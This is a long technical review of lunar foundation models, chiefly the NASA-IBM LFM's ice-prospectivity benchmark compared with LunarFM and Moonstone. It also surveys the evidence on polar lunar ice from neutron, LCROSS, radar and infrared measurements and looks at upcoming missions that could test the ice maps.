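Fraccaro and colleagues attribute the lead to pretraining on lunar data and to an architecture designed to take in several maps at once. The LFM has a separate input layer for each map. With patches 8 pixels wide, each map becomes 1,024 tokens, and the encoder receives 8,192 in all. It can therefore compare the temperature in one place with the slope or shadow there.

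The ImageNet models take a single image as input, so the team stacked the maps as bands, like the colours of a photograph. There are nine bands because aspect takes up two. The network's first layer mixes the bands, which makes it harder to treat each map differently.

The random-initialization control, which has the LFM's separate inputs but no pretraining, helps separate the two explanations. Its RMSE of 0.0397 is better than that of every ImageNet model except SwinV2-B. (Fraccaro and colleagues write in their conclusion that it beat five of seven such models, but their table lists six.) The architecture therefore seems to help, though not enough on its own to put the LFM first. Pretraining lowered the RMSE by 26%, to 0.0293. The two copies of the LFM again used different learning-rate schedules, so the size of the benefit is approximate.

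The frozen encoder's result supports the case for pretraining. The encoder did worst of all on the coarser crater test, but here it beat the control, even though all of the control's weights could change during training. Of the eight input maps, only slope and aspect had been image layers in pretraining, so what the encoder learned must have been general enough to help with unfamiliar maps. The input layers for the other six had no pretrained weights, and the team presumably trained them along with the output layers.

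ResNet-50 had a 13% higher error when it started from ImageNet weights than from random ones, although ImageNet weights had improved its results on craters and volcanic patches. Features learned from ImageNet's everyday colour photographs may be poorly suited to a stack of temperature and shadow maps. If so, beating ImageNet models is less of an achievement here than in the other tests.

Patch size is another possible factor. ViT-B MAE's error was more than twice the control's, although the two encoders are similar in size. If ViT-B MAE used its standard 16-pixel patches, each would cover 3.8 km of ground, compared with 1.9 km for the LFM's. Larger patches make it harder to reproduce sharp edges. Fraccaro and colleagues do not report a run that changes only the patch size, or one in which the LFM receives the maps as a single stack.

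The two papers also seem to disagree about how the maps were fed into the competing models. Fraccaro and colleagues say the bands were joined at the first layer. Patil and colleagues, who report identical scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B, describe a "multimodal fusion decoder" that combines features after the encoder. The released code should show which description is right. If the bands were joined at the first layer, a fairer comparison would give SwinV2-B a separate input branch for each map.

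### Whether the model had already seen the test ground

Most of the area in the ice test lies in the polar caps. The team used parts of the caps for pretraining and held out other parts for testing.

Patil and colleagues promise held-out test tiles only for tiles drawn from the pretraining collection. The ice patches are a separate product, cut from polar maps, and neither paper says that the 25 test patches lie in held-out areas.

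They probably do not all fit there. Together the test patches cover up to

25 × 61.44² ≈ 94,000 square kilometres

or about 16% of the ground within 10° of the poles. The team aimed to reserve only about 10% of the data for testing. Unless it held out much more at the poles, some of the test patches must include ground that it had assigned to pretraining or validation.

Any overlap should matter less than it would for craters. The LFM's pretraining data did not include the prospectivity map or most of its inputs, and it included ice-stability depth only as an average over each polar tile. The score is also meant to depend on the inputs in the same way everywhere, so memorizing a particular crater would help little. Still, the LFM may have been pretrained on the slope and aspect of some test areas, while the ImageNet models were not. Researchers could check by comparing the patches' coordinates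 with SomBench's catalogue and scoring the patches in held-out areas separately.

### A target made from the model's own inputs

The more serious limit is that the target is a fixed calculation on the eight layers the model receives. This would be true even if every test patch were new to the model. Ordinary mapping software with the original settings could repeat the calculation with an RMSE of zero. The LFM's RMSE of 0.0293 therefore measures how closely it approximates a known formula, as with the slope maps it generated from elevations.

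This test measures how closely a model matches the computed map, so a good score is not evidence that ice is present. If the map gives a dry crater floor a value of 0.8, a model that predicts 0.8 gets full marks for that pixel, while one that correctly predicts a low chance of ice loses points. If the experts gave too much weight to shadow, or the thermal model's temperatures were too high, a model would score best by reproducing the resulting errors in the map.

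The labels for craters and volcanic patches are also imperfect, but they are people's judgements about features visible in images, so an expert can look at the photograph again and dispute a crater rim. The ice map can't be checked this way, because no one can tell by looking at the eight polar layers whether the ice is there.

An overlay of this kind works pixel by pixel, so a very simple model might do well. The 108 training patches contain up to

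108 × 256² ≈ 7.1 million pixels

each with its eight inputs and the correct score. A small network or a set of decision trees could learn from these pixels one at a time, without looking at their surroundings. Fraccaro and colleagues did not include such a baseline. If it matched the LFM, the test would say little about the value of a large image model for this task.

It might even score higher than the image models, because they also have to restore the fine detail inside each patch. In Fraccaro and colleagues' sample predictions, the LFM keeps the edges of shadowed areas sharp where ConvNeXt-B blurs them. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how well each network preserves fine detail, which is useful in a map but separate from how well the network predicts where ice could survive.

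### Which inputs carry the information

The team also ran an ablation, starting with slope and aspect and adding the other maps one at a time. It repeated each run with three seeds and compared the LFM with ConvNeXt-B. The table gives the RMSE at each step.

| Inputs | NASA-IBM LFM | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slope and aspect only | 0.1981 | 0.2083 |
| Ice-stability depth added | 0.0434 | 0.0614 |
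| Maximum temperature added | 0.0412 | 0.0522 |
| Permanent shadow added | 0.0393 | 0.0513 |
| Density of permanent shadow added | 0.0403 | 0.0509 |
| Distance to permanent shadow added | 0.0398 | 0.0517 |
| Curvature added | 0.0288 | 0.0437 |

Slope and aspect alone are not enough for either model. To put the error of 0.198 in context, the scores in the main test imply how much the map itself varies:

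standard deviation = 0.0293 ÷ √(1 − 0.9884) ≈ 0.27

Predicting the average score for every pixel would give an RMSE of about 0.27. With slope and aspect, the LFM reproduces a little under half of the variation in the map. Adding ice-stability depth raises this share to about 97%.

The ice-stability layer therefore contains most of the information needed to reproduce the map, since it already reflects temperature, terrain and shadow. This is why adding the temperature map and the three shadow maps afterwards makes so little difference, but those maps may still be important to the formula. If the team had added maximum temperature first, that map might have produced the large drop instead. Removing each layer in turn from the full set would give a fairer ranking.

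Curvature is the exception among the later layers, as it came last and still cut the LFM's error by 28%. In principle, a model could estimate curvature from how slope and aspect change between neighbouring pixels. It may not have learned to do so from 108 patches, or the curvature map may contain detail from finer elevation data. The drop suggests that the formula uses curvature information the model did not get from the other seven layers. This experiment cannot show whether curvature has much to do with real ice.

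With three inputs, the LFM does about as well as ConvNeXt-B does with eight. Fraccaro and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining helps even with few inputs, but the two models also differ in architecture. They did not run the random-initialization control with three inputs, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. SwinV2-B, a stronger competitor than ConvNeXt-B, scored 0.0377 with all eight inputs, better than the LFM with seven or fewer.

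### What a learned version of the formula could add

The best defence of the test is that it measures a narrower but still useful skill. Polar researchers have many maps and few labels, and need a model that can combine maps it has not seen before. The LFM learned to do this from about a hundred patches and did it better than the competing models. Because the target is known exactly, the test can also measure errors without the disputes that arise over crater labels.

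Learning from fewer inputs could be valuable where some maps are missing. But the three-input version saves less work than it seems to, because one of its inputs is ice-stability depth. Someone still has to run a thermal model to produce that map, and the same kind of model can also supply maximum temperature. Good predictions from elevations and photographs alone would be more useful. Slope and aspect by themselves failed, and the team did not test elevation or photographs as inputs.

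Replacing the fuzzy formula with a neural network saves no time, because applying the formula takes only simple arithmetic. The slow steps are likely the simulations of heat and shadow that produce the input maps. An AI model could save time by predicting those maps from the terrain, but the ice test gives the model the finished maps.

Coyan and colleagues designed the prospectivity model so the team can adjust it in near-real time as VIPER collects data. They also plan to use the final version to extend the rover's results across the poles. If a drill finds dry soil in several places with high scores, the scientists can change the weights and recalculate the map. A fine-tuned LFM would reproduce the old map until someone retrained it, so the formula is more convenient for this purpose.

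The LFM would be more useful if researchers fine-tuned it on the rover's measurements instead of the formula's output. It might learn a relation between terrain, temperature and ice that the experts had not thought of, and training it first on the prospectivity map could give it a reasonable starting point. But the rover will supply far fewer labels, since a 20 km drive would cross only about 80 pixels of this size, compared with the millions in the training patches. Before the mission, researchers could check how well the model learns from so few labels by fine-tuning it on prospectivity scores from a simulated route and testing it on the rest of the region.

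## What direct measurements say about lunar ice

There is good evidence of water ice near the Moon's poles, but nobody has drilled into it or measured how much there is. A prospectivity map is only as good as its agreement with physical measurements, and each measurement method reaches a different depth and covers a different area.

| Method | What it detects | Depth | Area per measurement | Main result |
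|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron counts | Hydrogen | About 0.5 m | 15 km map pixels | Extra hydrogen near both poles |
| LCROSS impact | Water thrown up by a crash | Top metre or two | One spot in Cabeus crater | About 5.6% water by mass |
| Infrared spectra | Ice on the surface | A few millimetres | About 280 m | Ice in about 3.5% of cold traps |
| Ultraviolet brightness | Frost on the surface | Under a thousandth of a millimetre | 240 m map pixels | Patchy frost, up to about 2% by mass |
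| Radar | Thick ice or rough ground | A few metres | 75 to 118 m | Disputed |
| Images of shadowed ground | Bright patches | Surface only | About 2 to 10 m | No large sheets of ice |

### Hydrogen and the LCROSS impact

Lunar Prospector's neutron counts gave the first broad evidence of lunar ice, because they implied extra hydrogen in the soil near the poles. The mission's team estimated that this hydrogen could represent several hundred million tonnes of water. But hydrogen in any form affects these counts, including hydrogen from the solar wind and hydrogen bound in minerals.

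The pixels of the hydrogen map are also wider than most shadowed craters. If a crater floor fills 5% of a pixel and contains 10% water by mass, and the rest of the pixel is dry, the pixel averages 0.5% water, the same as if the water were spread evenly across it. In *Lunar polar craters*, Eke, Bartram and colleagues (2013) cite a reconstruction of the neutron maps in which some shadowed craters seemed to hold much more hydrogen than others.

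The strongest evidence of buried ice comes from the Lunar Crater Observation and Sensing Satellite (LCROSS). On 9 October 2009, NASA crashed an empty rocket stage into a shadowed part of Cabeus crater, near the south pole. A second spacecraft followed about four minutes behind and analysed the light passing through the debris before crashing too. Its spectrometers identified water vapour and grains of water ice.

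The LCROSS team estimated that the instruments' field of view contained about 155 kg of water, and that water made up 5.6 ± 2.9% of the soil by mass. The uncertainty is large partly because the team also had to estimate how much soil was in view. The rocket stage could have brought some water, though engineers had vented its leftover propellant to reduce this risk.

The result comes from one site, which NASA chose partly because the neutron data showed so much hydrogen there. Eke and colleagues warn against assuming that other shadowed craters hold as much.

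### Frost and images of the dark floors

Even a permanently shadowed crater gets a little light, reflected from its sunlit rim. The Moon Mineralogy Mapper, an infrared instrument on India's Chandrayaan-1 orbiter, recorded this light, and researchers searched it for dips at three wavelengths that ice absorbs. They found the pattern in only about 3.5% of the cold traps, the places cold enough to keep ice. Such faint light gives noisy spectra, so they also checked the candidate sites against temperature, laser and ultraviolet data.

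An ultraviolet instrument on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter observes the Moon's surface by starlight and the faint glow of hydrogen in space. Frost absorbs strongly at wavelengths below about 165 nm and much less above that, so comparing the surface's brightness in the two ranges can reveal it. In some of the coldest areas, the difference in brightness is consistent with 0.1% to 2% frost by mass. Very porous soil also looks dark in the ultraviolet, which complicates the estimate.

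The coldest ground near the south pole also tends to reflect pulses from the orbiter's laser altimeter more strongly. Frost could explain this, but so could soil that has darkened less with age. None of these methods can detect ice under even a centimetre of dry soil.

Cameras can also photograph crater floors by the same reflected light. Images from Kaguya's Terrain Camera of the inside of Shackleton crater, at the south pole, show no bright patches of nearly pure ice. ShadowCam, a NASA camera on South Korea's Danuri orbiter, is about 200 times as sensitive as the NAC and has pixels about 1.7 m wide. Its published images show boulders and small craters in the dark, but no large sheets of ice. A few per cent of ice mixed into the soil would barely change its brightness, so these images are compatible with the LCROSS result.

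### The 600 million tonnes

According to IBM Research, a radar on Chandrayaan-1 detected ice in 40 craters near the north pole, and NASA put the amount at 600 million tonnes. The figure comes from NASA's 2010 announcement of results from Mini-SAR, the radar it had supplied for the Indian spacecraft. NASA presented the ice as found in the headline but acknowledged in the text that the radar signal was "not uniquely diagnostic of either roughness or ice".

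Mini-SAR transmitted radio waves 12.6 cm long with circular polarisation, meaning that their electric field rotates as they travel. A single reflection from a smooth surface reverses the direction of rotation. Scientists therefore compare two parts of the echo, using the circular polarisation ratio (CPR):

CPR = power with the original rotation ÷ power with the reversed rotation

The CPR is about 0.3 over most of the Moon, but above 1 in some places. Clean ice can raise it because radio waves enter the ice and bounce off many internal flaws before coming back. Rocks can also raise it, because a wave that bounces off the ground and then off the side of a boulder reverses its rotation twice and returns with its original rotation.

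Scientists had good reasons to suspect ice. Jupiter's icy moons Europa, Ganymede and Callisto have a CPR of around 1.5, and shadowed craters on Mercury also have high values. Neutron measurements later supported the presence of ice on Mercury. Researchers had already argued over radar results from the Moon in the 1990s. One group saw possible ice in echoes from the Clementine spacecraft, while others found high CPR values on sunlit ground, where ice could not last.

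The Mini-SAR team based its argument mainly on where the high values occurred. Fresh craters have high values inside and outside the rim, because an impact scatters rocks over the whole area. But more than 40 craters, 2 to 15 km across, had them only inside. Paul Spudis, the team's leader, argued in Smithsonian magazine's *Ice at the north pole of the Moon* that it was not geologically reasonable to expect fresh, rough ground inside a rim but none outside. In 2013, he and his colleagues used data from Mini-RF, a similar radar on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and reported that these "anomalous" craters were much more common near the poles.

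The radar did not measure the thickness of any ice. Spudis reasoned that ice would have to be tens of wavelengths thick to produce the signal, and so assumed at least 2 m of fairly pure ice. NASA counted a cubic metre of ice as a tonne, so the total implies an icy area of

600 million m³ ÷ 2 m = 300 million m², or 300 square kilometres

If rocks caused the high CPR, there is no reason to assume a 2 m layer and the estimate has no basis.

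Eke and colleagues tested the ice explanation on 42 of the same craters, 33 of them anomalous. They scaled the anomalous craters to the same size and averaged their radar maps. The highest values formed a horseshoe around the walls, while the centres were similar to the ground outside. CPR did not appear to follow temperature inside the craters, although it should if ice were responsible.

Repeating the analysis with Mini-RF data produced the horseshoe again, but in a different part of the averaged crater. The ground had hardly changed between the two missions, so the horseshoe must have shifted because the radars pointed in different directions. Radar waves strike a wall facing away from the spacecraft at a shallow angle, and CPR rises as the angle gets shallower.

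Distortion in the maps exaggerated the effect. A side-looking radar places each point by how long its echo takes to return, which squeezes slopes facing the radar into few pixels and stretches slopes facing away. The stretched slopes also had high CPR, so they inflated the average for a crater's interior. This distortion, together with errors in the spacecraft's position, could shift a feature on the Mini-SAR map by up to 5 km.

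Eke and colleagues also answered Spudis's argument about rims. The anomalous craters are deeper for their width than typical polar craters, so their walls are probably steep enough to shed loose soil and keep rocks exposed. On the gentler ground outside, small impacts have had time to break up and bury the rocks. A crater of intermediate age could therefore be rough only on the inside.

Sunlit craters support this explanation. Eke and colleagues cite Fa and Cai (2013), who found the same range of CPR values in anomalous craters near the poles and far from them. In one sunlit crater, camera images showed boulders inside but not outside. The researchers could not check dark polar floors this way at the time, but ShadowCam's images now make it possible.

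More recent radar data have not settled the dispute. *Chandrayaan-2 Dual-Frequency SAR (DFSAR)* (2021) reports measurements at two wavelengths, roughly 12 and 24 cm. Fresh craters had the same average CPR at both, but anomalous craters had higher values at the shorter wavelength. The difference could come from rock size or from the material, and the researchers left its cause to later work.

On balance, the evidence suggests that rocks and slopes are the main cause of the signal in the north-polar craters. IBM's figure of 600 million tonnes is therefore best read as an early estimate that depends on a disputed interpretation.

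The craters could still contain ice. Ice and lunar soil affect radio waves in similar ways, so radar could easily miss a few per cent of ice mixed into the soil. At Shackleton, an earlier radar study cited by Eke and colleagues set an upper limit of 5% to 10% ice by mass in the top metre, though it considered roughness the more likely explanation for the high CPR. That limit would allow about as much ice as LCROSS found at Cabeus.

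NASA noted in its announcement that the radar total was comparable to Lunar Prospector's estimate. This agreement is weak support, because a neutron map with 15 km pixels cannot show whether the hydrogen is in the same craters. In SomBench, Patil and colleagues use newer radar mosaics, with corrections for terrain and viewing direction that deal with the distortion in the older maps. However, a high CPR can still mean either ice or rocks.

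### Water in sunlit soil

In 2020, scientists reported water on the sunlit Moon using SOFIA, a NASA and German telescope carried by a Boeing 747. They detected infrared light at about 6 µm, a wavelength that distinguishes water molecules from hydroxyl, which is one hydrogen atom bonded to one oxygen atom. The water was in soil around Clavius, a large crater in the southern hemisphere. Exposed ice would quickly turn to vapour there, so the molecules are probably trapped in glass or sheltered between grains.

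IBM Research says a cubic metre of lunar soil could hold as much water as a 12-ounce bottle, or about 0.36 kg. If the soil weighs 1,600 kg per cubic metre, water would make up about 0.02% of its mass. A cubic metre of soil like that at the LCROSS site would hold about 90 kg of water, roughly 250 times as much. IBM also applies its figure to the Moon's whole surface. But SOFIA's first detection covered only a small range of latitudes, and the scientists thought the water was probably a local phenomenon.

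SOFIA's result helps explain how water survives on the Moon, but it is not evidence of ice in polar craters. It would also be a poor label for an ice map, because the ground at Clavius is sunlit and warm.

### Missions that could check the ground

As of early December 2026, no mission had drilled into lunar polar ice. Intuitive Machines' IM-2 lander carried a drill and a mass spectrometer to the Mons Mouton area in March 2025, but it landed on its side and the drill could not reach the soil.

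NASA's VIPER rover offers the best chance to test the prospectivity map. NASA cancelled the mission in 2024 but later revived it. Blue Origin is due to deliver the rover in late 2027 under a contract worth up to $190 million, according to NASA. Xinhua's *美航空航天局公布月球车最新研发进展及任务规划* (2026) reports that the rover was fully assembled and undergoing final tests in Houston in October. It will travel on Blue Origin's second Blue Moon MK1 lander. EarthSky's account of NASA's Moon Base plans gave autumn 2026 as the earliest date for the first lander's flight.

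VIPER's neutron spectrometer will look for hydrogen as the rover drives. At selected stops, a drill will bring up soil from as deep as 1 m, and infrared and mass spectrometers will identify water and other substances in it. These instruments can distinguish ice from other sources of hydrogen and show roughly how deep it lies. The rover runs on solar power, so it can make only short trips into permanent shadow.

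China's Chang'e-7 has an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a small craft that hops. Its target is Shackleton crater, about 21 km wide. The hopper is designed to enter permanent shadow and measure water and its isotopes, according to Space Daily's *China built Chang’e‑7 to place a rover and hopping probe* (2026). Isotopes are forms of an element with different masses, and their proportions could help show whether the water came from comets or the solar wind.

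The China Manned Space Agency called off Chang'e-7's flight in August, when the probe was already on the launch pad. The agency said only that the probe did not meet launch conditions (Xinhua, *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year*, 2026). Kovac thought a typhoon was a likely factor (*China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon*, 2026), while Tomaswick suspected a technical problem (*China Postpones the Chang’e-7 Mission*, 2026). Both expect a launch no earlier than 2027, but no new date has been officially set.

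### How to test an ice map in the field

A fair test would use a copy of the map that nobody changes after the rover lands. Coyan's team plans to update its map during the mission, but results from the first drill holes can't test a map that has been adjusted to fit them. Before landing, researchers should publish the map's scores, the planned drill sites and a definition of success, such as at least 0.5% water by mass somewhere in the top metre.

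The rover would also have to drill where the map gives low scores, even though mission planners will prefer promising places. Finding ice in most of the holes drilled in promising places would prove little about the map if ice were just as common elsewhere.

Suppose the rover drills eight high-scoring and eight low-scoring sites, and finds ice at six of the first group and one of the second. There are 11,440 ways to choose which seven of the 16 sites have ice. Of these, 224 put exactly six in the high-scoring group and eight put all seven there. If the scores were useless, the chance of a result at least this good would be

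(224 + 8) ÷ 11,440 = 2%

If the split were four and three instead, the chance would be 50%, and the test would give no reason to trust the map.

This calculation treats the sites as independent, so they should be far apart, because two holes on the same crater floor share most of their history. Scale is another difficulty, because a map pixel is 240 m wide and a drill hole is only a few centimetres wide. If ice lay under 30% of a pixel, a single hole would miss it 70% of the time, and four widely spaced holes would all miss it about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Neutron readings between the holes would help show how patchy the hydrogen is.

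Different results would point to different problems with the map:

| Result | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Dry soil at high-scoring sites | The ground is cold enough, but little water arrived or impacts removed it |
| Ice at low-scoring sites | Shadows too small for the 240 m pixels keep the ground cold |
| Ice much deeper or shallower than expected | The thermal model has the wrong soil properties |
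| Good predictions at Mons Mouton, poor ones at Shackleton | The experts' choices suit only one region |

Researchers should test a simple map of maximum temperature at the same sites. If it separated icy from dry ground equally well, the other seven layers would have added nothing useful there. The NASA-IBM LFM should be tested separately, but 16 holes would hardly be enough to distinguish its map from the formula it learned to imitate, because their scores typically differ by only about 0.03. A version fine-tuned on real measurements could differ more, and would need to be tested at new sites.

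Researchers could already do a rough check of the prospectivity scores against the hydrogen map in SomBench, because the prospectivity formula does not use that map. They could average the roughly 3,900 prospectivity pixels inside each hydrogen pixel and see whether places with higher average scores have more hydrogen. They would have to compare places at similar latitudes, since both hydrogen and cold ground become more common towards the poles. A match would not show whether the hydrogen is in ice.

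## How other lunar foundation models compare

At least two other groups have trained foundation models on measurements from lunar orbit. A European-led partnership announced LunarFM in January 2026, and two researchers released Moonstone in July. No published test appears to compare either one with the NASA-IBM LFM on the same task, but the models' designs and the quality of each team's tests can still be compared.

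### LunarFM

The AI research company Trillium Technologies (2026) announced LunarFM on 14 January in *Talking to the Moon*. It developed the model in partnership with the Luxembourg Space Agency and the European Space Resources Innovation Centre. Google Cloud, NVIDIA and two smaller companies provided computing and technical support. The partners mainly want to find resources, such as titanium ore, that a lunar base could use.

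The technical paper, *LunarFM* (Girona-Mata, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), followed in July. It describes a model that takes in 18 channels, or single-band maps, from six instruments on three missions: seven colour bands from the WAC, four gravity maps, three maps from Diviner, two radar maps, an elevation map and a brightness map from the Clementine spacecraft. The team used finished global maps, so the model learned from one view of each place rather than the many in SomBench.

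The team cut the maps into chips half a degree on a side, from 70° south to 70° north:

720 × 280 = 201,600 chips

Each chip is about 15 km from north to south. Chips narrow from 15 km wide at the equator to 5 km at 70° latitude because lines of longitude converge. The team left out the poles because several maps have gaps there and the lighting is difficult, so LunarFM cannot help in the search for polar ice.

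LunarFM is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by rebuilding hidden parts of its input. The program resizes each chip to 112 × 112 pixels and divides the channels into seven groups. It then cuts each group into 196 patches, 1,372 in all, and hides 85% of them. The encoder processes the remaining 206 or so, and small decoders rebuild the whole chip. Training reduces the average squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the real ones.

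The main product is a set of embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers that summarises one chip. A chip contains 18 × 112 × 112 = 225,792 values, so its embedding is about 294 times smaller, which Trillium rounds to 300. The embeddings for the whole mapped area would take up about 620 megabytes at standard precision, so a geologist could work with them on a laptop.

### How well the embeddings work

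In LunarFM's titanium test, the team simulated a geologist who can label only ten chips. They drew five at random from areas that experts had outlined as rich in ilmenite, a titanium mineral, and five from places with very little titanium. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the embeddings of these ten chips and used it to predict titanium across the mapped area.

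Over 20 repetitions, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.784 with the reference map, with a spread of 0.025. The method was less reliable when the team chose all ten chips at random. The average fell to 0.653 and the spread rose to 0.267. The outlined areas touch only about 800 chips, so a random set of ten would include at least one of them only about 4% of the time.

The test is weaker evidence for the embeddings themselves. The reference map is calculated from WAC bands that LunarFM also receives as input, so a simple formula would reproduce most of it, as with the ice-prospectivity map. Girona-Mata and colleagues did not train the same random forest on the original channels for comparison, and they leave this to future work.

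Trillium's announcement describes a different titanium test, in which the model produced a global map from eight Apollo samples. The July paper does not include this test. The test may have used an earlier version of the model, since FDL Lunarlab's *A Lunar Foundation Model* gives 113.3 million weights and the July paper gives 109.8 million.

The team also trained random forests on 20,000 chips to map iron, magnesium, aluminium and titanium oxides. The maps broadly agree with the reference maps, but again there is no competing method for comparison. In a similarity search, the user picks a chip and the program finds others with similar embeddings. The team judged the results by eye.

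The most informative test used labels in 49 classes from the USGS geological map. A classifier predicted the most common geological unit in each chip from the chip's embedding alone. The team tried three ways of separating the training and test areas. Macro-F1, in the last column, accounts for both missed units and false matches, and gives rare units as much weight as common ones.

| Area held out for testing | Right on first guess | Right within three guesses | Macro-F1 |
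|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagonal bands across the map | 33.6% | 60.9% | 23.7% |
| Eastern fifth of longitudes | 19.8% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Northern fifth of latitudes | 14.6% | 28.6% | 5.0% |

Diagonal bands put training areas near every test area. When the team held out one large region, accuracy fell by about half, partly because some geological units hardly occur elsewhere. The NASA-IBM LFM's crater scores might also fall if SomBench held out a whole region instead of scattered zones, although craters vary less between regions than geological units do.

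### Moonstone

Moonstone (Prasad and Mazumder, 2026) is a smaller project by two researchers, one at the Finnish Meteorological Institute and the other at the German Climate Computing Centre. It combines 28 channels from five missions on one global grid, with pixels about 237 m wide at the equator. Unlike LunarFM, it includes infrared bands from the Moon Mineralogy Mapper, as well as Lunar Prospector's maps of iron and titanium.

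The model is also a masked autoencoder, with changes to deal with gaps in the maps. Radar covers only about 17% of the Moon, for example, while gravity covers all of it. The program hides less of the scarcer data:

share hidden = 0.75 + 0.15 × (share of the Moon covered − 0.76)

This comes to about 66% for radar and 79% for gravity. About half the time, the program instead leaves one or two groups of channels fully visible and hides 90% of the others, so the model has to predict one instrument's data from another's.

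Where a group has no data, the encoder ignores it. In a test with a frozen encoder, removing this step lowered accuracy at naming geological units from 52.4% to 47.8%. The channels in each of the seven groups share one input layer, so the model can use the shape of a mineral's spectrum across eight infrared bands. Giving each channel its own layer lowered accuracy to 49.1%.

Training took about 40 GPU-hours on H100 processors, compared with about 1,100 for the NASA-IBM LFM's final run. Prasad and Mazumder then tested the model on six tasks, using 2,430 patches, each 2° on a side. Mean IoU here is IoU averaged over the classes.

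| Task | Measure | ImageNet model, frozen | No pretraining | Moonstone, frozen | Moonstone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Geological unit, 49 classes | Accuracy | 33.2% | 40.1% | 52.4% | 56.3% |
| Surface age, 5 classes | Accuracy | 50.4% | 58.7% | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| Iron and titanium | R² | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Thermal maps from other data | R² | 0.812 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.987 |
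| Craters over 10 km | Mean IoU | 0.542 | 0.621 | 0.698 | 0.768 |
| Lava plains or highlands | Mean IoU | 0.867 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

The iron and titanium task is a poor test of the model, because the model's inputs include the two Lunar Prospector maps used to calculate the correct answers. Each answer is a map's average value over the patch, so simply averaging the input values would give an almost perfect score.

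The gains over "no pretraining" are also hard to interpret. Prasad and Mazumder describe this baseline as a copy of the encoder with random starting weights in the main text, but as a small three-layer convolutional network in the supplement. If the supplement is right, the 16-point gain on geology includes the effect of a larger network. They also trained an ordinary masked autoencoder on the same lunar data, which is a better control. With a frozen encoder, it reached 44.8% on geology, so Moonstone's design added 7.6 points. Sampling error on 2,430 patches is only about one point, but they report no repeated runs for the main results.

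Prasad and Mazumder drew their pretraining samples from the whole Moon, including the test patches. In a harder version of the test, they trained the classifier on patches within 60° of the equator and tested it on patches between 70° and 80° latitude. Accuracy fell only from 56.3% to 51.2%, but the encoder had already been trained on unlabelled maps of the test area. The standard test also gives the poles too much weight, because patches measured in degrees get narrower there. About 22% of the patches lie beyond 70° latitude, where only 6% of the surface is.

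One experiment compared Moonstone with TerraMind, the Earth model whose design the NASA-IBM LFM uses. After fine-tuning on the lunar tasks, TerraMind reached 41.6% on geology and Prithvi-EO-2.0, another Earth model, reached 42.0%, both far below Moonstone's 56.3%. This is some evidence that pretraining has to use lunar data. However, the added layer that converted 28 lunar channels into the bands the Earth models take as input may have lost information. The NASA-IBM LFM itself might do better or worse than Moonstone on the same task.

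### How the designs differ

| | NASA-IBM LFM | LunarFM | Moonstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nearly 2 million tiles, 42 to 53 terabytes | 201,600 chips, about 46 billion values | One global grid, about 30 billion values |
| Image channels at regional scale | 11 | 18 | 28 |
| Finest pixels | About 1 m | About 135 m | About 237 m |
| Polar coverage | Both poles, but under 1% of tiles | None beyond 70° | Both poles, with many gaps beyond 70° |
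| What the model predicts | Codes | Pixels | Pixels |
| Test tasks | Craters at two scales, volcanic patches, ice prospectivity | Titanium and other elements, geological units, similarity search | Six tasks on geology, composition, temperature and large craters |
| Public files | Data, model, code | Data, model, embeddings, code | Data, model, code |

Patil and colleagues note that SomBench has more than 150 times the data volume of Moonstone. Much of that volume is repetition, because the same ground appears in many tiles, each with its own copy of the elevation and other maps. Moonstone's files also repeat data, storing the same maps in several formats. SomBench's real advantages are its metre-scale images and its many views of the same ground under different light. At regional scale, the NASA-IBM LFM receives fewer channels as images than either of the other models.

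The choice between predicting pixels and predicting codes affects how a model deals with uncertainty. Suppose a hidden patch on a crater wall is equally likely to be in shadow, with a brightness of 0.1, or in sunlight, with a brightness of 0.9. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that matches neither. Its error is then

0.4² = 0.16

compared with an average of 0.32 if it picks one of the two at random. A model that predicts codes can instead give each possibility a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Its output keeps both possibilities, so it has no reason to blur them together.

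Predicting pixels also has advantages, one of which is that it doesn't require training tokenizers first. Squared error also penalises a gravity value less when it is nearly right, which the loss on codes does not. LunarFM and Moonstone mostly use maps with standardised lighting, which have less of the uncertainty about shadows that makes codes attractive for single photographs. Each method may therefore suit its own data, but no team has trained both kinds of model on the same lunar data.

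Prasad and Mazumder tried the Dirichlet method that the NASA-IBM LFM uses to choose which data to hide, but dropped it after preliminary experiments showed no clear improvement over hiding patches evenly. Their model predicted pixels, so the method may still help a model that predicts codes.

The designs also suit different users. LunarFM's embeddings are precomputed, so a researcher with a few labels can make a rough global map on an ordinary computer. But each embedding describes a whole chip, so it can indicate that the area is rich in titanium but not where in the chip the titanium lies, and it cannot take account of a new photograph. The NASA-IBM LFM needs a graphics processor and more preparation, but it can process new images and draw boxes or outlines around small features.

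This division is not absolute, because LunarFM's weights are public too, and its encoder produces separate numbers for each patch, about 1 km wide, that could support finer maps. Moonstone's results suggest that broad regional properties need less fine-tuning than the exact shapes of objects. Fine-tuning raised its score on large craters from 0.698 to 0.768, but on lava plains only from 0.928 to 0.936. The frozen version was also slightly worse on craters than a U-Net trained on elevation data, which scored 0.712. The NASA-IBM LFM also did badly on craters when its encoder was frozen.

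### Who was first

IBM's announcement fairly calls the NASA-IBM LFM one of the first lunar foundation models. In May 2025, *The Moon's Many Faces* (Sander, Tenthoff and colleagues) already used the term for its model of NAC images from Apollo sites. Zadrozny and Wittmann presented Soma, the forerunner of the NASA-IBM LFM, at a conference later that year. Trillium then announced LunarFM as the "world's first" multimodal foundation model for lunar exploration.

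Trillium's claim is too broad, since Sander and colleagues had already combined four kinds of data. The LunarFM team made a narrower claim in a workshop abstract, *LunarFM* (Girona-Mata, Goski and colleagues), calling its model the first foundation model designed to unify data from multiple lunar instruments. That may be true if Soma's conference abstract does not count. The July paper does not claim to be first.

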